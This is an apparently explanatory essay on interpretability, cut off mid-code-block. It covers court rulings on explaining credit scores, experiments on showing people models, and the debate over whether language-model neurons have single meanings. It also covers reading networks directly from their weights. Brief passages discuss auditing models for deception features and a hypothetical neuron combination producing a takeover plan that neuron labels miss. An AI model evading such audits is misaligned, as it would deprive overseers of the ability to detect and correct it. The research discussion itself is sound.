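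The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Anyone who can run a model can produce such statements without reading its weights. They are easy to understand but can be selective. Under the Florida rule list, a 22-year-old man with two past offences gets a prediction of arrest. The prediction would have been different if he had either committed one fewer offence or been 24. Both statements are true, but one makes the prediction sound much more reasonable, and the company chooses which to give him.

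### How courts have applied the ruling

Later cases have dealt as much with who has the right to an explanation as with what it must contain. Four people sued Schufa over its answers to requests they made in 2023. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), Schufa had sent them tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities, and referred them to the internet for more. In 2025, a Dresden court ruled that Schufa should have told them how much weight it gave to the various factors.

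On 21 October 2026 the German Federal Court of Justice overturned those judgments because the Dresden court had not established whether the scores had harmed the four people. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) explains that claimants need only show that someone refused them a contract around the time Schufa supplied the score, and don't have to prove a direct link. The judges agreed with the claimants that the answers from 2023 were inadequate. A German law due to take effect on 20 November 2026 will require Schufa to explain its calculations whether or not a person was harmed.

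Courts have disagreed about whether calculating a score is an automated decision. A Stuttgart court held that it is not, according to Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026). An Austrian court held that it is when other companies rely heavily on the score, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. Under the Stuttgart approach, the credit agency in the phone customer's case would not have made an automated decision, because it only produced the score and the phone company refused the contract.

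The right also has limits when the information is not about the person asking. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that general economic statistics used in a scoring formula are not personal data in themselves. The ruling reversed an order for a credit agency to hand them over, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026). A person may therefore be entitled to learn how an agency used her data, but not to receive everything she would need to repeat the calculation.

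### What people gain from seeing a model

The CJEU assumed that a short explanation would help people more than a formula. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a separate question, whether people benefit from seeing how a model works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model.

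The model added up weighted features, with $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these weights and others saw only the predictions. Some had a model with two features and others had one with eight. Everyone saw the same flats and, except for one unusual flat on which the two models disagreed, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the experimenters presented the model.

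In the first experiment, 1,250 people judged twelve flats. Those who saw the numbers in the two-feature model were best at guessing what their model would predict. They also rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who used the eight-feature model as a black box. But they followed the predictions no more closely than that group did, although people would have made better estimates on ordinary flats by simply accepting what the model predicted.

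The last flat was invented, and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, making it much too high. Although the price per bathroom was on the screen, people who could see the model's numbers stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw only a black box. A second experiment with 750 people, using prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave the same result.

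Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy with the numbers to notice that the flat was odd. Their next two experiments support this explanation. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the numbers no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, some saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the numbers did worse again when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one.

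So transparency is not harmful in general, and a one-line warning was enough to prevent the harm. The participants were also lay people, and a surveyor might have spotted the three bathrooms immediately. The model was very simple and was not a neural network. But the result makes it hard to believe that showing people more of a model's workings automatically helps them catch its errors. In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions, and their price estimates were the least accurate of any group with a model.

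The numbers distracted lay people but helped the researchers, who could see that the model assigned a high value to bathrooms whatever the rest of the flat was like. They used this to design flats on which the model would make errors.

### Accountability through other records

Another proposal is to judge a system by its history and behaviour rather than its inner workings. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing a program's code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding its owner to account. Publication may be insufficient because the public cannot tell whether the published program is the one that made the decisions, and unnecessary because the owner can prove certain things about a program while keeping it secret.

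One tool they recommend is a cryptographic commitment, which works rather like a sealed envelope. A credit agency combines its formula with a secret random number, runs the two through a special function and publishes the resulting short code. Nobody can work back from the code to the formula, and the agency can't later find a different formula that gives the same code. If a customer complains, a judge can ask for the formula and the random number, repeat the calculation and check the result against the published code.

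A further technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets the agency keep the formula secret even from the judge. The agency can prove mathematically that the formula it committed to gives a certain score for a certain person's data, without revealing anything else about the formula. The Austrian phone customer could have demanded such a proof to check that the score she received came from the formula used to assess her for the phone company.

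With these tools, an agency can prove that it fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone, but not that the rule is a good one. It could commit itself to a formula that penalises everybody in one district, and then prove that it had applied the formula faithfully. Kroll and colleagues therefore want developers to build systems that can also be proved to have particular properties, such as not using a person's religion, though somebody still has to decide which properties matter.

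In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) goes further and questions whether opacity is as much of a problem as most people think. Like Lipton, she complains that the term "interpretability" has no precise meaning. She also argues that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as knowing whether a system is reliable or discriminates, and that they may be able to find this out more directly. For example, if a bank's model is supposed to treat men and women equally, an investigator can compare its decisions about them and examine its training data.

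People treat many other things they don't understand this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it worked. Krishnan's argument seems right as far as it goes. A patient does not normally want to understand a diagnostic program for its own sake, and would rather have an opaque program that is right than a readable one that is wrong.

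Tests reveal only the problems they happen to cover. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on some images, which refers to the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's body. Such a network could do well on more images from the same hospitals and then fail when one of them bought new equipment. Someone might discover the problem by testing the network elsewhere, but anyone who could see what it was using would not need to think of that test. The asthma patients in the pneumonia model are a similar case.

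People can also learn little about causes from outcomes. During the Californian wildfires of 2018, an air-quality model used by Google rated the air as good when other measurements indicated that it was dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. People could tell that the model was wrong without seeing its weights. But Rudin points out that outsiders will never learn why it went wrong, so they can't judge whether the company has fixed it.

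### Disclosure to overseers only

If lay people gain little from a formula but experts can use it to find faults, one solution is to give it only to the experts. De Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, proposes full transparency for oversight bodies but advises against it for the general public. He fears that public disclosure would expose personal information in the training data, help people cheat the system, and make companies lose their competitive advantage. He also expects the public to gain little, because the models are hard to understand.

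These fears do not all apply equally to weights. Publishing weights does not mean publishing the training data, although a model may have memorised some of it. Rudin doubts the argument about cheating, because people should be able to raise a well-designed score only by doing what it is meant to reward. If people can improve their credit score without becoming more creditworthy, the score needs fixing. This argument is more persuasive for credit than for fraud detection, where criminals who knew the rules could change their behaviour just enough to avoid detection.

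The CJEU chose a similar arrangement for trade secrets. A company that considers its method secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access that would reveal a trade secret. The customer gets an explanation she can follow, which the authority can check against the material the company submitted.

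That check matters because a clear explanation can be false. Dun & Bradstreet's customer received information that did not fit the decision about her. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added two numbers was clear but wrong. In each case, someone with only the explanation could not have reliably found out what the system had done. Critics who prefer explanations to weights therefore still need someone to have access to the model.

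But relying on an official overseer alone is risky. In the Austrian case, the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had disclosed nothing new since the ruling. The customer had to sue the council as well. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a German court had to order Hesse's data protection commissioner to act against Schufa. Publication would let a university or a consumer group examine the model without waiting for an authority to act.

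Overseers also need to be able to use what they receive. The Vienna court appointed an outside expert to tell it what to ask for, even though that case was only about a credit score. An authority that received the weights of a large language model would be no better able to explain the model than its developers are. Sending the weights would be worthwhile if the authority's experts could use them to find problems that they would miss by testing the model from outside.

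## Do the parts of a network have single meanings?

An expert who receives a network's weights must first decide which parts of the network to examine. The file already divides the network into neurons, since each neuron has its own incoming and outgoing weights. If each neuron has one meaning, people can label the neurons one by one. But if neurons mix unrelated meanings, the expert must first find better parts to label, which in practice means training a second network, a sparse autoencoder.

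*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* explains why single meanings matter. If a model represents everything as features, and each feature means one thing, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

Researchers have gone back and forth on whether individual neurons have single meanings. In 2017 a team at MIT found that individual neurons in image networks could closely match recognisable concepts, as Quartz reported in *MIT researchers can now track AI's decisions back to single neurons*. By 2023 much of the field had given up on interpreting individual neurons and turned to autoencoders. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped produce the evidence against single meanings, argued that he and his colleagues had misread it.

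### The cat and car neuron

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Chris Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues described the neuron in *Zoom In* (2020). Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes their description: it "responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

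Superposition seemed to explain why one neuron would respond to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Few pictures show both, so sharing a neuron would do little harm. On this account the pairing is arbitrary, since cats could have shared a neuron with teapots instead, and a reader learns almost nothing from knowing which things share a neuron.

Cammarata reads this neuron differently in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published on 15 October 2026 through Goodfire, the interpretability company where he works. He had looked hundreds of times at the pictures that activate it before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common, and saw that it was a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames,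 and that rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

People can find a similarity between almost any two things, so the extra pictures matter more than the cats and cars. The dobermann is especially useful because a neuron for animal faces should respond to it. The evidence would be stronger if somebody had written down the prediction before looking. The cat legs in the 2020 description also fit a V less obviously than the faces do.

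Cammarata has since narrowed the claim. He first wrote that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". On 30 October he revised this to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Researchers could test the original wording by showing the network a bare V drawn on white paper. It would be right if the V activated the neuron as strongly as a cat does. Under the revised wording, the label "V shape" explains why cats and cars share a neuron, but may not be enough to predict how active the neuron will be.

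He reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons like this, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. He finds them by asking how he would describe a neuron to someone without listing groups of nouns.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining neurons that look polysemantic are cases of what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts with one function and then adds related ones, each building on an earlier one. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only that it detected "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic, although each step between them was small.

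Another neuron, in a leading language model, was active mainly on "pr" but also on strings of apparent gibberish in web addresses. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. He then decoded the strings, which were in a format called Base64, and found more "pr" words, according to an account quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*. (In Base64, "pro" becomes "cHJv".) The neuron had seemed to respond to unrelated things only because the encoding hid the "pr" words.

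Cammarata's experiments on InceptionV1 are harder to dismiss than these examples, which could be lucky finds. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He now finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

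Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This is not what we would expect if a shortage of neurons makes a network combine unrelated things, because the smallest version should then do so the most. Cammarata himself decided what counted as easy to interpret, but he has put the retrained network online for others to inspect.

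He withdraws another piece of the old evidence. In 2019 he and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

None of this rules out superposition, which very small networks do learn under the right conditions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can have several meanings without any superposition. For example, two features can have arrows at right angles, so that they never interfere, but if both arrows run diagonally between the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features. The cat and car neuron therefore does not prove superposition, and explaining that neuron another way does not show that large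 networks avoid superposition.

*Signal in the Noise* supports Cammarata on a narrower point. It reports experiments to find concepts that seem unrelated but interfere with each other inside a model. Interference patterns shared by two small language models also predicted the behavior of larger models from other families. This suggests that the groupings are not purely accidental, since accidental ones should differ from one model to the next. But people may still be unable to make sense of a grouping that many models share.

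### How many neurons have one job

The figures that drew most attention concern language models, and they count neuron poles instead of neurons. In a network with ReLU, an activation is never negative. Many current language models use a different kind of neuron:

```
activation = SiLU(g) × u
contribution = activation × w
```

Here g and u are two separately weighted sums of the neuron's inputs, and w is its list of outgoing weights. SiLU, a smoother relative of ReLU, stays close to zero when g is negative, so g works as a gate. When g is positive, the activation has the same sign as u. If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times w to the model's running totals. If u is −2 instead, the neuron subtracts that amount. Positive and negative activation are the neuron's two poles, and they can have different functions.

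In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He also examined a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, and about 70% had one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in the same model interpretable.

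Cammarata used AI tools, and he acknowledges in a long footnote how much his results depend on choices such as how far to count weak activations. The strongest activations of one neuron are about the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. The tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. An automated judge listed several unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it read only the text before each activation. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of the poles he checked in more detail are not arbitrary mixtures, though he says the samples were small.

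The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different tests, so the jump between them doesn't measure progress, as thezvi also warns. The 2023 project used GPT-4 to write a description of each neuron, then had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the description alone, and scored how well the predictions matched. A neuron with one clear job could fail because the description was clumsy or the prediction poor. In the new audit, a pole passes if the passages that activate it have one main job in common, even if nobody could predict exactly when it will be active. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises older work that used a third measure, in which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of neurons in an ordinary transformer, and for 60% after a change to the activation function.

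| Model | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ordinary transformer | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis for the neuron | 35% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Activations predicted from a description match the real ones | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | The neuron pole has one main job | about 90% |

Only the two middle rows concern the same model, and they use different tests. Sampling error could shift the 70%, which comes from a sample of 500, by about four points either way, far less than changing the test does. Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the figure in the last row. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles pass in 81% of neurons. Even those neurons can have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign.

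Cammarata says he doesn't think a single score is very important. He included one because early readers of the essay felt lost without it, and he cares more about why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for a scientist who wants to know how networks learn, but the unexplained remainder still matters to someone checking a model. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, each with two poles, for a total of about 3.3 million poles. Between 65,000 and 130,000 of those, or 2 to 4%, would be poles that nobody can explain.

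### Replies to the essay

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". Interpretability researchers were cooler. (Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, has a commercial interest in networks being interpretable.)

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, correctly objected that the essay contained no rigorous evaluation. Cammarata had largely acknowledged this by calling it a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary. He responded to Potts by promising a technical paper, which Goodfire published in November.

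Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK. For example, Cammarata says the neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" has one job with offshoots, where a stricter judge would count two or three jobs. In the essay he defends such groupings by saying that the network treats their meanings as similar. This is hard to refute, because the main evidence for that similarity is that the meanings share a neuron. Nanda's objection stands until somebody measures similarity in a way that doesn't depend on that neuron.

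Nanda also worries that neuron labels may be incomplete. In his deliberately silly example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might help produce a plan for taking over the world, but only when a neuron for socks is also active. Correct labels for both neurons would not reveal this. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and far more groups of three or four.

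Jacob Hilton, another researcher in the field, made the related objection that neurons do nothing alone and that people still have to work out how they connect into circuits. In the hand-made exclusive-or network, for example, "active when both inputs are on" describes neuron h2 perfectly, but a reader also needs its output weight of −2 to know that the network computes exclusive-or. Cammarata doesn't deny this, and his essay recommends studying neurons and circuits together. He expects the work to get easier because every explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword.

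Some evidence suggests that neurons can serve as the units of circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits in language models directly through neurons. These circuits had as few parts as circuits built from autoencoder features and accounted for the models' behaviour equally well. This removes one of the main reasons for preferring features, though it leaves open whether people can understand every neuron in these circuits.

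### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

The promised paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses experiments instead of a count of jobs. Cammarata is one of its five authors. The experiments were on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its groups of neurons for each token.

Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations at every step raised the loss by only 2.9%. This is encouraging, because a reader can then concentrate on a few strong activations. But the loss is an average, so a 2.9% rise could mean that every prediction got slightly worse, or that the loss on one token in a hundred almost quadrupled while the rest stayed the same. The difference would matter a great deal to someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

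Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted these small circuits into groups called modes. This partly answers Nanda's objection, because the grouping depends on connections and not just on whether a person finds the texts similar. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that the others are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

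They then wrote descriptions of neurons with the help of AI agents and tested them in three ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- They switched a neuron off and substituted activations that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired.
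- They had a model write new text from the description. It activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random passages seldom mention any American state. A description as vague as "American states" would pick out the right passages nearly as well as "Colorado". Passages about Utah would be a better test. The other two results are stronger. Writing text that beats ten billion tokens would be very difficult with a wrong description, and the repair experiment measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. Its main limitation is that it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of a neuron's influence to activations above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd.

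The figures for removing weak activations also come from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models, measuring the share of neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, both well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues reported. Because the total number of neurons grows faster than the share falls, the number kept rises about twentyfold. The largest Gemma 3 has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons, so it needs nearly 290,000 neurons to predict one token. Bigger models may have cleaner neurons, as Cammarata argues, but anyone interpreting them has to account for many more neurons at once.

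### Judging a neuron by what it adds

All of these descriptions start from the text that activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what the neuron contributes to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap, who both worked at Anthropic (Shone through its fellowship programme), used the company's Jacobian lens to see which words a neuron makes more likely.

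One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, adds "John" both when it is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is active for the author of the Gospel of John. Judged by these inputs alone, the neuron looks like a clear case of polysemanticity. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't include the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

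They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that their meaning stayed roughly the same in most of those layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So knowledge can be spread across many parts of a network and still be interpretable.

The "John" neuron has one meaning if we ask what it adds to the output, but two if we ask what activates it, since it responds to both passwords and Gospels. We need the first answer to explain why the model wrote "John" and the second to predict when the neuron will next affect the output. Part of the disagreement between Cammarata and his critics probably comes from confusing these two questions.

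A transformer also has parts other than neurons. Attention heads contain no neurons, and the running totals that pass from layer to layer combine the contributions of many neurons. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, told The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that he expects researchers to need different tools for each part, and that layers of neurons are the part that is already fairly tractable. In Goodfire's work on image models, the models represent a rabbit in a few dimensions instead of one, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

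### Whether autoencoder features are better parts

Autoencoder features are the main alternative to neurons as the parts to interpret, and early results favoured them. In 2023 Anthropic researchers scored neurons and features from a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. In a test of two image networks, 481 participants recognised a common pattern more reliably in the pictures that activate a feature than in those that activate a neuron. This is direct evidence that not every neuron has a single clear meaning.

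A list of a network's parts should also come out the same each time it is made. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. The resulting dictionaries had surprisingly few features in common. One dictionary might have a single feature for Texas where another has separate features for Texan cities and Texan politics. Both could be accurate and useful, but neither would be the definitive list of the model's features. An auditor who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary therefore can't be sure that another wouldn't have one.

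Neurons avoid this problem, because they are part of the model and stay the same however often people study it. But Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the set of texts researchers used. A separate and harder test is whether the same neuron appears in models that started from different weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses this test to look for meaningful neurons, on the reasoning that a neuron found in several models is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

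Features have also been less useful in practice than people hoped. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes, small classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, did better than methods based on autoencoders. Goodfire staff describe the same experience in the podcast *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, on tasks that included detecting made-up statements, harmful intent and personal information. Neuronpedia lists AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model's behaviour, whose title includes the claim "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders".

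Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons also usually detected harmful text less well than probes (classifiers trained on labelled examples), though better than a search for keywords or similar passages. The neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering. Doing worse than a probe doesn't count decisively against neurons or features, because a probe finds only what someone has already labelled, and people want a list of a network's parts largely to find things they didn't think of. But it does suggest that features show what the model represents less directly than their tidy labels imply.

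The most awkward result comes from autoencoders trained on transformers that had random weights and so had learned nothing. In a revised account published in January 2026, the researchers reported that several common summary scores for autoencoders often failed to show whether features reflected anything complex that a model had learned. Some features of trained models clearly did come from learning, but a high average score is not enough to show this, perhaps because ordinary text already consists of many rare, overlapping properties, which even a random network largely preserves. An autoencoder could then recover structure from the text, and researchers could mistake it for structure in the model.

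### A measurement that would decide between them

Counting how many parts have one meaning will not settle the argument, because each side can choose its own standard. Prediction leaves less room for choice. Researchers would pick neurons at random, write a description of each from one set of texts, and then fix the descriptions. On new texts they would predict every activation, weak ones included, put the predictions in place of the real activations, and calculate

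```
share restored = (loss with parts off − loss with predictions)
                 ÷ (loss with parts off − original loss)
```

Suppose that switching off a thousand neurons raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.50, and that replacing their activations with ones predicted from the neurons' descriptions brings it back down to 2.10. The descriptions then account for 80% of the neurons' effect on the loss. The test should use new texts that include near misses, such as mentions of Utah for a neuron described as responding to Colorado. Researchers should also predict which words the model will become less likely to write when a neuron is off, so that the test covers what the neuron does as well as what activates it.

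Tigges and colleagues have done part of this. The most important comparison would put neurons, autoencoder features and random directions through the same test, with descriptions of the same length. If random directions did nearly as well as neurons, the neurons' scores would mostly reflect the skill of whoever wrote the descriptions. If neurons did much better than random directions and about as well as features, a published weight file would already contain the right parts, and readers wouldn't need to train second networks to find them. If features clearly did best, readers would still need those networks, and would have to explain why two of them disagree.

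The researchers should replace many neurons at once, up to whole layers, because Nanda's example of pointed objects and socks would pass any test of one neuron at a time.

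## Can weights be read directly?

Researchers who describe neurons usually run the model on text and record what happens. In principle they could skip that step, because the weights and the architecture determine everything the network does. Researchers have tried to work out a network's behaviour from its weights alone, both by hand and with machines, and in November 2026 a group at MIT claimed that one of the latest language models could do it.

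### Networks trained to read weights

In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) asks why researchers don't simply train a second network, a meta-model, to turn weights into interpretations, though he allows that the idea may be naive. Training a meta-model requires a large collection of ordinary networks whose properties are already known, and *Model Zoos* (2022) provides such collections. Researchers give the meta-model each network's weights, have it predict a property such as accuracy, and adjust it until its predictions match the known values. They hope it will then predict the same property for networks outside the collection.

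This has grown into its own field, which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews. According to Atkinson, much of the work has recovered the settings of the training run, such as the learning rate, and how well the network performs on new examples. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that a tool called WeightWatcher predicts trends in performance from statistics of the weight matrices, without any training or test data. That could help someone choose between two downloaded models, but it doesn't show how either reaches an answer.

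The method is hard to extend from predicting a network's accuracy to explaining how the network works, because a meta-model needs labelled examples. A computer can measure the accuracy of ten thousand networks overnight, but nobody has correct explanations for that many.

Ahmed describes one project, Weight Oracles, that trains language models to work through a small transformer's calculations from its raw weights. Ordinary code handles the steps that involve no weights. The models reached up to 99% accuracy on held-out examples. But running the transformer gives the same outputs with less effort, and people want a reader of weights to produce an account shorter than the calculation.

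### A network of 432 weights

People have trouble explaining how even networks small enough to fit on a page work. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed.

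ARC has an unusually strict standard for explaining a network, which is that the explanation must predict the network's accuracy by deduction from its weights. Anyone can estimate that accuracy by running the network on random inputs, so ARC wants the deduction to come at least as close to the true figure with the same amount of computing.

The networks it has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read the numbers one at a time and carry their hidden activations from one step to the next. For a sequence of two numbers, *a* and then *b*, ARC built a perfect version by hand:

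```
after a:   h1 = ReLU(a)             h2 = ReLU(−a)
after b:   g1 = ReLU(b − h1 + h2)   g2 = ReLU(h1 − h2 − b)
score for "first"  = g1 − g2
score for "second" = g2 − g1
```

Since h1 − h2 always equals *a*, the score for "first" is *b* − *a*. This score is positive exactly when *a* is smaller than *b*, which makes *a* the second-largest of the two numbers.

The trained network of this size has ten weights and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 pairs. ARC could explain even this error rate. In the cases where it matters, the network multiplies *a* and *b* by separate numbers, which should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, and then compares the results. It therefore makes mistakes only when *a* and *b* are almost equal, which, by a geometric calculation, should happen about once in 2π × 2,048, or about 13,000, pairs.

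The 432-weight network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One roughly holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Others hold the largest number so far with one position left out. These help with the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest.

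ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other eleven neurons have many more strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the hand-made version. So its researchers know a good way to do the task, but not how the trained network does it. They would consider it a major breakthrough to predict the trained network's 95.3% accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random testing does.

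The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, since researchers have explained the much larger modular addition network far more completely.

### Four game-playing networks

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post that Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab published on 2 November 2026, has the subtitle "LLMs can natively read & write neural network weights". Most of its experiments used GPT-6 Astra, a language model OpenAI released in September. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, thinks the post should have separated what a model can do with raw weights alone from what it can do when it can also write code and run the network. Matthew Honnibal, who wrote the language-processing software spaCy, called the post misleading for conflating the two.

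In the best-known experiment without tools, Takehi and his co-authors used four networks that had learned simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, a game about a chicken crossing a road. They pasted each network's weights into a prompt and asked Astra which game the network played. Astra had to answer in a single response, without a calculator or code. Willison checked that the four prompts were identical apart from the weights. Astra recognised all four games, although it called Freeway "Frogger", another game about crossing a road.

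Willison then tried Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on his laptop. It named Pac-Man after 46 minutes, Breakout after 52 and Pong after 65, and was still working on Freeway when he published.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test at the Alan Turing Institute in London, during a three-day study of the MIT claims. As a control, they shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, which destroys whatever the network has learned but leaves the prompt looking much the same. The table gives the number of correct answers:

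| Model | Real weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 12 | about chance |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 12 | about chance |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 11 of 12 | not given |
| Kimi-K3 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 of 132 | 17 of 116 |

The best models must therefore have got the answer from the weights. Willison was probably lucky with Qwen. Given its success rate on each game at the Turing Institute, Qwen would name Pac-Man, Breakout and Pong correctly, with one attempt at each, about one time in nineteen.

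Models also guess when they cannot read the weights, and their confidence does not reliably indicate when they are guessing. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

### What the first layer gives away

Naming the game requires only a small part of the network's computation. The prompt explained the inputs. For each of the 100 squares on the board, the network has separate inputs for the agent (the piece it controls), moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Each of these 500 inputs has a weight into each of 32 neurons, so the first layer contains about 16,000 of the network's roughly 17,000 weights. Each weight in that layer belongs to a known square and a known kind of object.

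The blogger Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code can turn this layer into a picture. For each input, calculate

```
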